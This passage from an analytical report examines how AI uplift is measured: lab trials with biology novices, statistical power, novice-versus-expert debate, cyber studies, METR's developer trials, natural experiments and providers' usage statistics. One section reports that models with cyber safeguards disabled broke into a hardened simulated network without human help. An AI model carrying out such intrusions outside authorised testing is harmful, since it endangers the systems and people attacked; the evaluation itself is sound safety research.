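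But many of the 56 had requested wrong pieces along with the right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used an unsuitable method. That left 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 succeeded. The success rate in the laboratory could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% based on the original count. The people who planned correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have done as well even with the right plan.

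Wrong advice from the models caused some of the planning failures. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Better models will remove failures caused by wrong advice but may not remove those caused by clumsy pipetting, which affects how long the trial's result stays useful. Hong and colleagues also found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine. But heavier AI users were no more likely to succeed at cell culture, so it isn't clear that more use would have helped.

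The pipetting barrier may also be lower than it sounds. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. The results from Active Site's comparison group, which had no teacher and no AI, fit this fairly well. More than half the group managed cell culture, but few completed the longer procedures.

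A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States also tested hands-on work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes how ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to get common laboratory bacteria to produce a protein, a task that takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI and three without it had succeeded.

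With five people in each group, this is hardly evidence of uplift. Even if AI had no effect, a first-attempt gap this large in its favour would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which makes the final totals harder to interpret. The pilot was more useful for showing how AI help goes wrong. In early tests with another version of ChatGPT, the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button on equipment that had none.

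Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't rely on significance tests, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer a detailed record of where participants succeed and fail. The later reanalysis of Active Site's notebooks supports the value of such records. These records can show how AI helps, but measuring total capability also requires estimating how much it helps, which takes many participants.

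### How many participants would be enough?

Suppose a trial has two equal groups, with success rates p₁ without AI and p₂ with it. For 80% power at the usual two-sided 5% threshold, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and threshold. Detecting a doubling from Active Site's 6.6% to 13.2% takes about 317 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Active Site's researchers used a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit and would need about 250 per group. The earlier figure of nearly 800 participants for an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations comes from a similar formula for continuous scales, 2 × 7.85 ÷ 0.2², which gives about 392 people per group.

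Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the comparison group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have given them 90% power to detect that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they expected. Given the comparison group's actual success rate, they calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

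Rarer skills require even larger trials. When p₁, the share of novices who succeed unaided, is small, detecting a doubling takes about 23.5 ÷ p₁ people per group. If one novice in a thousand can do something unaided, a trial needs about 23,500 people in each group to show reliably that AI has raised that to two in a thousand. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped run it. A trial four times that size is conceivable, but nobody will run a laboratory trial with 47,000 novices.

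This also makes it hard to choose a task. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend one that almost nobody in the comparison group can complete, since a task that most people manage anyway leaves little room for uplift. Such a task works well if AI raises the success rate from almost zero to 30%, but the trial will almost certainly miss a rise from 1% to 2%.

Active Site's null result is consistent with a wide range of effects. Of every 10,000 people like its participants, about 660 would complete the core tasks with the internet alone. With AI, the trial's confidence interval implies between about 160 and 1,730. These aren't numbers of potential attackers, because the participants had a free laboratory, supplies and paid time. The width of the range matters for diffuse uplift. If AI made millions of people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at something difficult, the total effect would be large,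 but a trial of 153 people would usually fail to detect it.

### Novices or experts?

Some of the disagreement about these trials is over who should take part. The case for testing novices starts from the fact that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would commit mass murder if they could, whatever their training. A country of 300 million people, 200,000 of them with biology doctorates, would then have 300 such people, of whom on average only 0.2 would have a biology doctorate. Each willing biologist would have to be about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as each willing novice for the two groups to pose equal danger.

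People who favour expert trials can accept this arithmetic, because a novice's chance of success may be so close to zero that a factor of 1,500 is quite possible. Their main argument is that experts should benefit from a new model before novices do, because experts know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. If governments wait for a novice trial to find a large effect, trained people may already have had dangerous help for some time. They can also point to historical cases. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence researcher sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

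There is a little evidence on how much experts gain from AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites an OpenAI trial of GPT-4 with 100 participants, half with doctorates in biology and half students. The trial found at most a mild, non-significant improvement in the accuracy of written answers about biological threats. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. In more recent tests by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written protocols with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, although none of their plans was fully workable. Both results fit the view that experts gain, but neither involved laboratory work.

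Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices. Experts vary more in experience, since one may have three years and another twenty, and that variation can hide a modest effect. METR adds that experts are difficult to recruit, that success is harder to define in novel research than in an established procedure, and that dual-use research needs closer oversight.

A crossover design would deal with the variation between experts. Each expert does two similar tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and researchers compare the two scores. If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.7, about 118 experts are enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, whereas a design with one task per person needs 785. The crossover design assumes that what people learn from AI in one task doesn't help them in the next, which is doubtful because AI can also teach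 the skills being tested.

People just below a dangerous skill threshold are probably the most informative trial participants for estimating how many people are above it. Few complete novices are close to the threshold, and some specialists have already passed it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. There appears to be no published laboratory trial of people in neighbouring fields. Novice trials are still useful for measuring how widely a skill is spreading, but a small effect on undergraduates does not imply a small effect on everyone.

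### Cyber skills

There are fewer human trials in cybersecurity, and the published ones are small. *Beyond Automation* (November 2026) describes a controlled study of 40 participants in penetration testing, which means making authorised attacks on a computer network to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired participants, mainly by experience, and randomly gave one member of each pair an AI programming agent. Matching reduces the chance that one group is more skilled. Even so, a trial of this size can reliably detect only large differences, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more if the benefit of matching is ignored.

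The researchers also ran the same agent alone on the same network, with the same testing budget, and it failed to gain access to any internal machine. The agent could not replace a person in that setting, so a trial of people with AI was the right way to measure what it added.

Other studies provide weaker evidence about causes. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) followed people who used AI during a 24-hour hacking contest, while AI agents attempted the same challenges separately. The study did not randomly assign AI use, so the people who relied on it most may have differed from the rest in skill or enthusiasm. Schachner (2026), in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, followed a single undergraduate with no hacking experience who used AI agents to attempt challenges from a national competition. The case can suggest where AI helps a beginner,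 but there was no comparison group.

Newer models may need much less from the person using them. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports results from the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network to date, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both of OpenAI's Astra models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt.

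If a model can carry out the whole task, a trial that measures how well people work with it may underestimate what they could achieve by letting it work on its own. The difference between novices and experts also matters less, because either could start the same agent. The number of people capable of the task would then be limited by how many can get access to such a model without its safeguards, which a trial of human skill doesn't measure.

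## Why are trials getting harder to run, and what can replace them?

A trial needs some people to work without AI. Active Site's novices did so for eight weeks, but professionals who already rely on AI are often unwilling. METR ran into this problem between its two trials with software developers.

### METR's two developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which used data from February to June 2025. METR paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to work on 246 tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers described each task in advance, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for it, so everyone worked both with and without AI.

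Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economists forecast a 39% reduction, and machine-learning specialists forecast 38%.

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to people working on mature code they knew very well. The researchers warned against applying the result to other kinds of work or later models.

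METR started a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both intervals from the second trial include zero. But METR (2026) was more worried that the trial was missing the people and tasks that AI helps most. More developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were withholding some tasks. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

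Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three, or 28% overall. If the developer keeps those three out of the trial, even a perfectly run trial will show a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably led to more refusals. But higher pay gets expensive as AI improves. Even at $50 an hour, a task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it costs $100 in the AI condition and $1,000 in the no-AI condition.

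Some developers were also less likely to finish submitted tasks if they couldn't use AI for them, and one finished none of those tasks. Others found it hard to report their hours because they did unrelated work while an AI agent was running.

METR concluded that AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that the trial was very weak evidence of how much more. It thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than estimated. The withheld tasks support that view, although errors in the reported hours could bias the estimates in either direction.

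METR is considering several other designs. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop them from choosing what to submit, but those tasks might not resemble their real work. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power.

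### Changing models, uneven skill and contaminated groups

Researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues also worried that the AI might change during a trial. Providers can update a model without announcing it. While planning a cybersecurity study, one interviewee noticed that a model had begun refusing more requests, and the earlier version was no longer available. If the model changes halfway through a three-month trial, the result doesn't describe either version. Providers could keep a fixed version available to researchers, but it may be out of date by the time their study is published.

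Participants also differ in how well they use AI. A beginner may gain little at first but a lot after six months of practice. Researchers can train everyone first or spread experienced users evenly between the groups. But training changes what the trial measures. A trial with untrained people estimates what AI adds now, while a government deciding whether a model is safe to release may care more about what people will do with it after a few years of practice.

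Participants also know whether they have AI, so their expectations can affect how they work. Drug trials avoid this with placebos, but researchers can't give participants a convincing placebo chatbot. They can at least keep graders from knowing who used AI, as Active Site did.

Another problem is contamination, where people in the comparison group use AI anyway. Suppose 80% of the AI group use it and 20% of the comparison group secretly do too. If AI affects only the people who use it, and affects them equally, the trial will measure 60% of the true effect. Detecting this smaller effect takes nearly three times as many participants as detecting the full effect would (1 ÷ 0.6² ≈ 2.8).

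Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested blocking AI websites, lending participants restricted laptops, and letting them admit at the end, without penalty, that they cheated. Rewards for good performance make participants try harder but also give the comparison group a reason to cheat.

Low use in the AI group dilutes the effect in the same way. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a field experiment in which Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, gave some customer service staff an AI assistant. Of those staff, 17.9% never used it and 6.2% used it in every chat. The study therefore estimates the effect of having access separately from the effect of use. This distinction matters for any total because multiplying the effect of use by the number of people with access would count benefits for people who never used the AI.

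### When one person's AI use affects someone else

Even a trial without any of these problems can give the wrong total, because adding up individual effects assumes that each person's result depends only on their own AI use. Researchers call it interference when other people's use also affects that result.

Suppose 100 equally good applicants compete for ten jobs. Without AI, any 50 of them would get five jobs on average. Now suppose 50 of them are given an AI assistant that improves their application letters, and they get seven jobs while the other 50 get three. A trial would show success rates of 14% with AI and 6% without it, a gain of 8 percentage points. Applied to all 100 applicants, that gain would mean eight extra jobs. But there are still only ten jobs, and the AI group's two extra jobs would otherwise have gone to the comparison group.

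*Generative AI and Asset Management* (2025) found that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned annual abnormal returns 3% to 5% higher than those of funds that didn't. Abnormal returns are those above what a fund's exposure to the market would predict. One investor can beat the market only if others fall behind it, so these gains can't be added up across investors. AI might still benefit society by making prices more accurate, but the adopters' extra returns don't measure that benefit.

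Interference can also make AI look less useful than it is. Suppose half of a company's 100 staff have AI and use it to build a spreadsheet tool that saves each of them two hours a week. They share it with the other half, who each save one hour. Comparing the two halves gives a gain of one hour per AI user, or 50 hours a week in total, when the real saving is 150.

Sometimes AI helps the person using it but makes more work for a colleague. In software, someone usually has to review new code and fix it later. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026 the gains for individuals had persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than those gains. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*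 (2025) similarly found that rework on proposed code changes increased after the arrival of GitHub's AI coding assistant, Copilot. Neither result establishes whether these problems outweigh AI's benefits, but a trial that timed only the person writing the code would miss the problems.

Researchers can capture some interference by assigning AI to whole teams or firms instead of individuals, so that a comparison between teams includes the ways teammates help or hinder one another. They can also give AI to a quarter of the people in some teams and three-quarters in others, then check whether the people without AI do better or worse when more of their colleagues have it. Both designs need many teams, and neither captures effects that spread across a whole market.

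### Phased rollouts

Companies often can't give a new tool to all their staff at once, so they could choose at random who gets it first and compare them with those still waiting. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called such rollouts an inexpensive and underused opportunity. Waiting for a new tool is easier for staff to accept than giving up one they rely on. The comparison ends once everyone has access.

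*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a large experiment of this kind, which followed 7,137 workers for six months and randomly gave about half of them Microsoft's Copilot for office work. Copilot users attended more large meetings at the very start, probably because many companies held training sessions for the tool. A rollout measures the effect of everything that comes with the AI, so researchers have to follow people long enough to separate lasting effects from those of the launch.

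Most rollouts are not random. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied Microsoft's rollout of two programming agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI. They used the output of engineers who never used an agent to predict what colleagues who used one between 5 and 11 January 2026 would have done without it. They measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a project. Over the next 16 weeks, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%).

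The adopters chose to use the agents, so they may have differed from their colleagues. As a check, Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis with a false start date in October 2025 and found no effect (−1.1%, interval −10.6% to +8.6%). This makes it less likely that the adopters were already pulling ahead, but they may still have taken up the agents just as they started work that needed more pull requests. Microsoft's engineers had used other AI coding tools for years, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools, not over working without AI. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot.

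The study also shows how easily AI use might spread into a comparison group. If more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager had recently used Copilot CLI, an engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high as if none had. This may be because engineers copied their colleagues, or because similar people work together.

Other accidents of timing could help separate the effect of AI from the choice to use it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) suggests looking for price changes, free versions that reach some regions first, and eligibility cutoffs in subscription programmes. People just above and just below a cutoff should be similar, except that only one group qualifies for the AI. AI companies know when and where such changes happen, so they are well placed to help researchers use them.

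### Random encouragement

Researchers can also leave everyone free to use AI and randomly encourage some people to use it more, for example by offering training. Nobody has to give anything up, which avoids the main problem in METR's second trial. The effect of AI is then:

effect of use = difference in results ÷ difference in use

Suppose 60% of the encouraged people use AI, compared with 40% of the others, and the encouraged group finishes 2% more work. Dividing 2% by the 20-percentage-point difference in use gives an estimated effect of 10%. This estimate applies only to people who use AI because of the encouragement, not to those who would have used it anyway or those who still refuse. With a 20-point difference, researchers also need about 25 times as many participants as in a trial where everyone follows their assignment.

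Large employers can provide that many participants. *Moving Laggards*, a trial registered for May to October 2026 at one of Europe's largest banks, was designed to assign about 10,000 employees to AI training, email nudges, both or neither. But the emails also encourage people to share useful ways of using AI, so the comparison group may hear about them too.

The calculation also assumes that encouragement affects results only by increasing AI use, which is doubtful for some kinds of encouragement. In *Mapping AI into Production*, researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised their production around AI. Those startups found 44% more uses for AI. But advice on reorganising a company might improve its performance even without AI, and the calculation would then overstate AI's effect.

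### Bans, suspensions and outages

Sometimes people lose access to AI for reasons that have nothing to do with them, which creates a natural experiment. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of research on AI and work, notes that such experiments are more realistic than trials, but that researchers have less control and often lack detailed data on what each worker did.

The best-known case is Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which lasted from 1 April 2023 until late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other countries from the change in Italy. This method assumes that without the ban, activity would have changed by the same amount in all four countries.

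Experienced Italian developers produced about as much overall as before, although they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. For two business days, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to record any productive activity, and the quality of their work also rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been slowing them down with faulty answers to complex problems.

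I would not put much weight on this result. An earlier version of the study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), emphasised a 50% drop in the likelihood that developers released software during the first two business days of the ban. The ban therefore looked harmful or helpful depending on which outcome and which developers were studied. *Beyond Code* (2025) also criticises Kreitmeir and Raschky for comparing only the four days before the ban with the four days after it, which is too short a period to detect longer-term effects. Italians could still use Copilot, and some seem to have got around the ban with virtual private networks, which hide a user's location.

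A national ban affects everyone in the country, so a comparison between countries includes the effects that Italians have on one another, which an ordinary trial can miss. But a few days may be too short for those effects to appear.

A more recent case involved much better models. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government told Anthropic in June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic shut both off for all customers. In *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, Hua (2026) used the 19-day suspension of Fable 5 to compare 297 Fable 5 users with 8,908 developers who used Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 throughout.

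The share of Fable 5 users' pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than when it was suspended (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). Fable 5 had scored about 11 points higher than Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test, so one might have expected a clearer difference.

But the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already getting 92.7% of their pull requests merged within a week. In a sample that Hua examined, 95% of the pull requests had been merged by the developer who wrote them, so a merge mostly meant that the developer was satisfied. A better model could have saved hours of work or produced better code without changing the merge rate. Most of the affected developers also switched to Opus 4.8, so the study compares two strong models and can't show what AI adds over working without it.

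Outages remove a tool from everyone for a short time, and they happen often enough for researchers to pool many of them. A team at Singapore Management University found that stock trading volume fell by roughly 10% of its average level when ChatGPT was down. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) estimated a 5.6% fall in trading by individual investors and found no significant effect in a placebo test.

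These results are good evidence that investors use ChatGPT when they trade. They are much weaker evidence about capability, because some people may just have waited an hour, and people who trade more don't necessarily invest better. An outage also interrupts people who have built their routines around AI. They may be less productive during it than if they had never had AI, or they may hardly notice because they can postpone the work.

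### Surveys

Asking people how much AI helps them is much cheaper than running a trial. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers, respondents reported a median speed-up of 3 times and median gains in value of 1.4 to 2 times. The sample is weak because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged AI's effect in the first trial.

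METR also looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

The first trial gives a rough idea of how large the bias could be. Developers thought AI had made them 1.25 times as fast, but it had made them 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated the speed-up by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing the survey's median speed-up by 1.5 reduces it from 3 to 2. The same correction turns the reported gains in value into anything from a small loss to a gain of about a third. These corrected figures aren't reliable estimates, because nobody knows whether the bias is the same for different people, newer tools and a question about value. But they show that the bias could be as large as some of the reported gains.

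Surveys may be more useful for following changes over time. The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show whether their forecasts match their later reports. The trend would still be misleading if people became more or less prone to exaggerate.

METR also asked what people would give up to keep access to AI for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary, but the question was hypothetical. METR suggests making it real by taking away some people's access for a month. Respondents would then have a reason to answer carefully, although the people most attached to AI might again refuse to take part.

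### Time estimates from transcripts

Transcripts avoid relying on memory, because they record what people actually asked AI to do. METR's study of 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff, which put the time savings at 1.5 to 13 times, had three steps:

1. One language model summarised each transcript, keeping the changes to the code.
2. Another estimated the time the work would have taken without AI, counting failed work as zero.
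3. METR divided this by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they had typed at least one message.

METR treats the results as soft upper limits on how much AI increased each person's productivity, because they cover only the work people chose to do with Claude Code. Someone who works four times as fast during four hours of coding and then spends four hours in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done that day.

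The estimates of time without AI are also uncertain. METR checked them against 34 human estimates and found that its own were usually within a factor of two or three, and mostly too high. When METR asked several of the staff how much faster AI had made them on the same work, every answer was below the estimate from their transcripts. People in METR's first trial had greatly overestimated their own speed-up, so transcript estimates that are even higher than self-reports are probably too high.

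Transcripts can still show ways of working that a trial might miss. The person with the largest time saving ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR suggests that trials where people do one task at a time may underestimate what AI can add for someone who works this way. It also proposes testing the transcript method against a randomised trial, but that would again require people to do some of their work without AI.

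## What do AI providers' usage records show, and what do they miss?

METR's transcripts came from seven of its own staff, whereas AI providers hold the conversations of hundreds of millions of people. OpenAI regularly publishes statistics on how those people use AI in a series called Signals, and Anthropic does the same in its Economic Index. Version 3.0 of Signals, released on 26 October 2026, covers 165 work activities across nearly 100 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT’s expanding world of work* (2026).

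### How conversations become percentages

OpenAI starts with a random sample, which in version 3.0 is a million messages from each month between July 2024 and September 2026. A message is a single prompt that someone types into ChatGPT. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, reports that the monthly sample used to be 300,000 messages and that OpenAI has revised the figures for earlier months.

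The share of AI use that appears to be for work depends on whether a provider samples one message per conversation or samples from all messages. If one conversation has nine messages about work and another has a single message about a recipe, the first method gives a work share of 50%, while the second gives 90% on average. OpenAI's 2025 paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, used the first method, and Signals uses the second. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* gives this as one reason their figures differ.

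Because of this difference, combining the 2025 paper's figures with those in version 3.0 could make non-work use appear to fall. The 2025 paper found that more than 70% of messages in June 2025 had nothing to do with work. In version 3.0, Rijo reports, the non-work share rises from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026.

Next, a language model labels each message so that no researcher has to read it. In the method OpenAI published in February 2026, software first removes personal details and separates the message from the user's account. The model's input includes up to ten earlier messages for context, with each message cut off at 5,000 characters. The model assigns one of 23 labels, such as translation or computer programming, which OpenAI groups into seven topics. It uses a separate prompt to classify whether the message is likely to be part of someone's work. Anthropic labels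 conversations in a similar way, by asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, and it built a system called Clio to count conversations without anyone reading them.

The labels can be wrong, so OpenAI compared them with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another company's chatbot had agreed to share for research. Using WildChat protects ChatGPT users' privacy, but they may use chatbots differently from WildChat users. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that public datasets skew towards casual use. A classifier that does well on WildChat may therefore make more mistakes on specialised work.

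The effect of these mistakes depends on how common the topic is:

measured share = (sensitivity × true share) + (false-positive rate × (1 − true share))

Sensitivity is the proportion of relevant messages that the classifier catches, and the false-positive rate is the proportion of irrelevant ones that it wrongly includes. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10%, a true fall in work use from 50% to 30% would look like a fall from 50% to 34%, which is too small but in the right direction. Researchers who know both error rates can also calculate the true share from the measured one. For a rare topic, however, false positives can far outnumber the relevant messages that the classifier catches.

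Finally, OpenAI gives more weight to messages from days that are under-represented in the sample, because its logging systems have not captured the same fraction of messages every day. In the first version of Signals, no weight was above 1.5 and weighting had only a minor effect on the results. Weighting can't correct for the absence of people whom OpenAI excluded entirely.

Before publishing usage figures, OpenAI adds random noise to them to protect privacy (differential privacy) and withholds any figure based on 100 or fewer weighted messages.

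### What the statistics can detect

The largest changes in Signals are in everyday use. In *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, Rijo (2026) went through all 24 published spreadsheets.

| Type of message | Share in July 2024 | Share in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Technical help | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
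| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

These are shares, so they don't show whether people use ChatGPT less for work than they used to. If total messages have grown by more than about 60% since July 2024, the number of work messages has gone up. That is very likely, because ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 700 million to 1.2 billion between September 2025 and September 2026 alone.

The fall in technical help is even harder to interpret. Signals leaves out Codex, so when a programmer moves there from ChatGPT, she drops out of the data and the published share of technical help falls, though she may be getting far more help than before. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the dataset probably under-represents business and technical use.

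Anthropic's records are a better example of usage statistics detecting something diffuse. Earlier Economic Index reports each used a seven-day sample. The March 2026 report, for instance, covered 5 to 12 February. For its latest report, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously, so it could track use by day and hour. Requests for recipes were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average, and people most often asked for sleep advice at around 5 a.m.

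The clearest spike was in US tax topics. On 14 April, the day before the filing deadline, they were eight times as common as on an average day in May. They stayed about as high on 15 April and dropped sharply on the 16th. No one could have detected the spike from a single question about a tax form, and a one-week sample from February would have missed it.

This spike was easy to find because taxes are a common topic, the increase was very large, and the deadline is well known. May is also a low baseline because most people have just finished their returns, so a comparison with March would probably have given a smaller multiple. A gradual rise in some skill over three years would have no deadline to line up with, and it would be hard to distinguish from changes in who uses Claude, which products they use or how Anthropic labels conversations.

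### Whose conversations are missing

Each provider's records cover only its own users. If people move from ChatGPT to Claude, OpenAI's records show less use and Anthropic's show more, while society's total use may not have changed. Someone who drafts a business plan with one assistant and checks it with another leaves each company with a record of only part of the project. The two companies also use different categories, so researchers can't simply add their statistics together.

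Neither company has records of open-weight models that people run privately. Their developers publish the trained models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and use them without sending conversations to a provider. Usage records can't show how much private use there is, which is a particular problem for estimating harmful use.

Signals also leaves out business accounts and people under 18. Anthropic's data are broader in one respect, because they include its coding agent and the traffic that businesses send directly to its API. But they omit businesses that use Claude through another company's service.

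Other exclusions depend on what users have done. The February 2026 method for Signals removed users who had opted out of training on their data, along with deleted conversations and accounts that OpenAI had deactivated or banned. OpenAI's June analysis, *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), also left out banned users. According to the version 3.0 documentation that Rijo quotes, OpenAI still excludes people who opted out of training or deleted their accounts. Banned accounts are not among the quoted exclusions, so it is unclear whether OpenAI now includes their messages.

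These exclusions probably have little effect on estimates of how often people ask for recipes, but they could greatly distort estimates of misuse. If one user in ten opted out of training, but half of the people with something to hide did, the sample would cover 90% of users and only half of the people of most concern. If OpenAI also removes banned accounts, the sample loses some of that remaining half because OpenAI has caught them. A larger sample with the same exclusions would still miss these people.

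### Why time and topics aren't uplift

Even complete records would not show what people would have done without AI. Two people might each spend half an hour asking Claude about the same tax deduction. One would otherwise have paid an accountant $200, so she saved that money. The other would have found the answer on a government website in ten minutes, so he lost 20 minutes. Both conversations would be recorded with the same topic and length. The 17% gain in output discussed earlier therefore rests on estimates as well as records.

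Time spent with AI can fall even as AI does more. Anthropic found that producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat but a single human prompt in Claude Code. A writer who switches from chat to Claude Code spends less time with Claude and hands over more of the work.

The amount of computation has similar problems, because a short answer about a drug may be worth more than a long piece of routine analysis. Anthropic measures computation in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and finds that conversations about better-paid occupations generally use more of them. Marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors, and conversations about their tasks use about 2.5 times as many tokens. But pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, and conversations about their tasks use about a twentieth as many.

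The topics of AI sessions don't show how much value the sessions add either. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports on a study of 207,049 Claude research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' working time. But the scientists Anthropic surveyed considered coming up with ideas and gathering data more important to their results. If data analysis wasn't limiting their research, speeding it up may have added less value than its share of sessions suggests.

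One OpenAI statistic comes closer to measuring new abilities. *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) analysed more than 800,000 messages from American users and found that 16.8% of work-related messages were about tasks associated with another occupation. A small-business owner might review a contract, or a marketer might fix a website. These uses may be diffuse uplift, depending on what the users would have done without AI. The business owner might have hired a lawyer, used a template or signed the contract unread, and her gain is different in each case. She may also have reviewed her own contracts for years, in which case the task is not new to her.

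In April 2026, Anthropic launched a survey and linked the answers of about 9,700 respondents to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions. Most reported gains in the speed (86%), scope (82%) and quality (69%) of their work, and 27% said they had saved money on services they would otherwise have had to buy. The answer about savings is particularly useful because it compares what respondents did with what they would have done without AI, although it relies on their memory.

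Linking the survey to usage also let Anthropic compare people who use Claude differently. Those who delegated whole tasks more often were more likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable, but about as likely as others to say that they were learning more. Anthropic can't rule out that people enthusiastic about AI both delegate more and give rosier answers. Heavy delegators were also more optimistic about their jobs, and accounting for how long people had used Claude made little difference to this finding, but length of use is only a rough measure of enthusiasm.

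The respondents also aren't typical workers. About 30% had computer or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of employed Americans, and only 12% were women. Anthropic excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, which removes many people who tried Claude and found it unhelpful. The developers in METR's study believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so the 86% figure is weak evidence about actual speed. The linked data are more useful for choosing which kinds of use to test in a trial.

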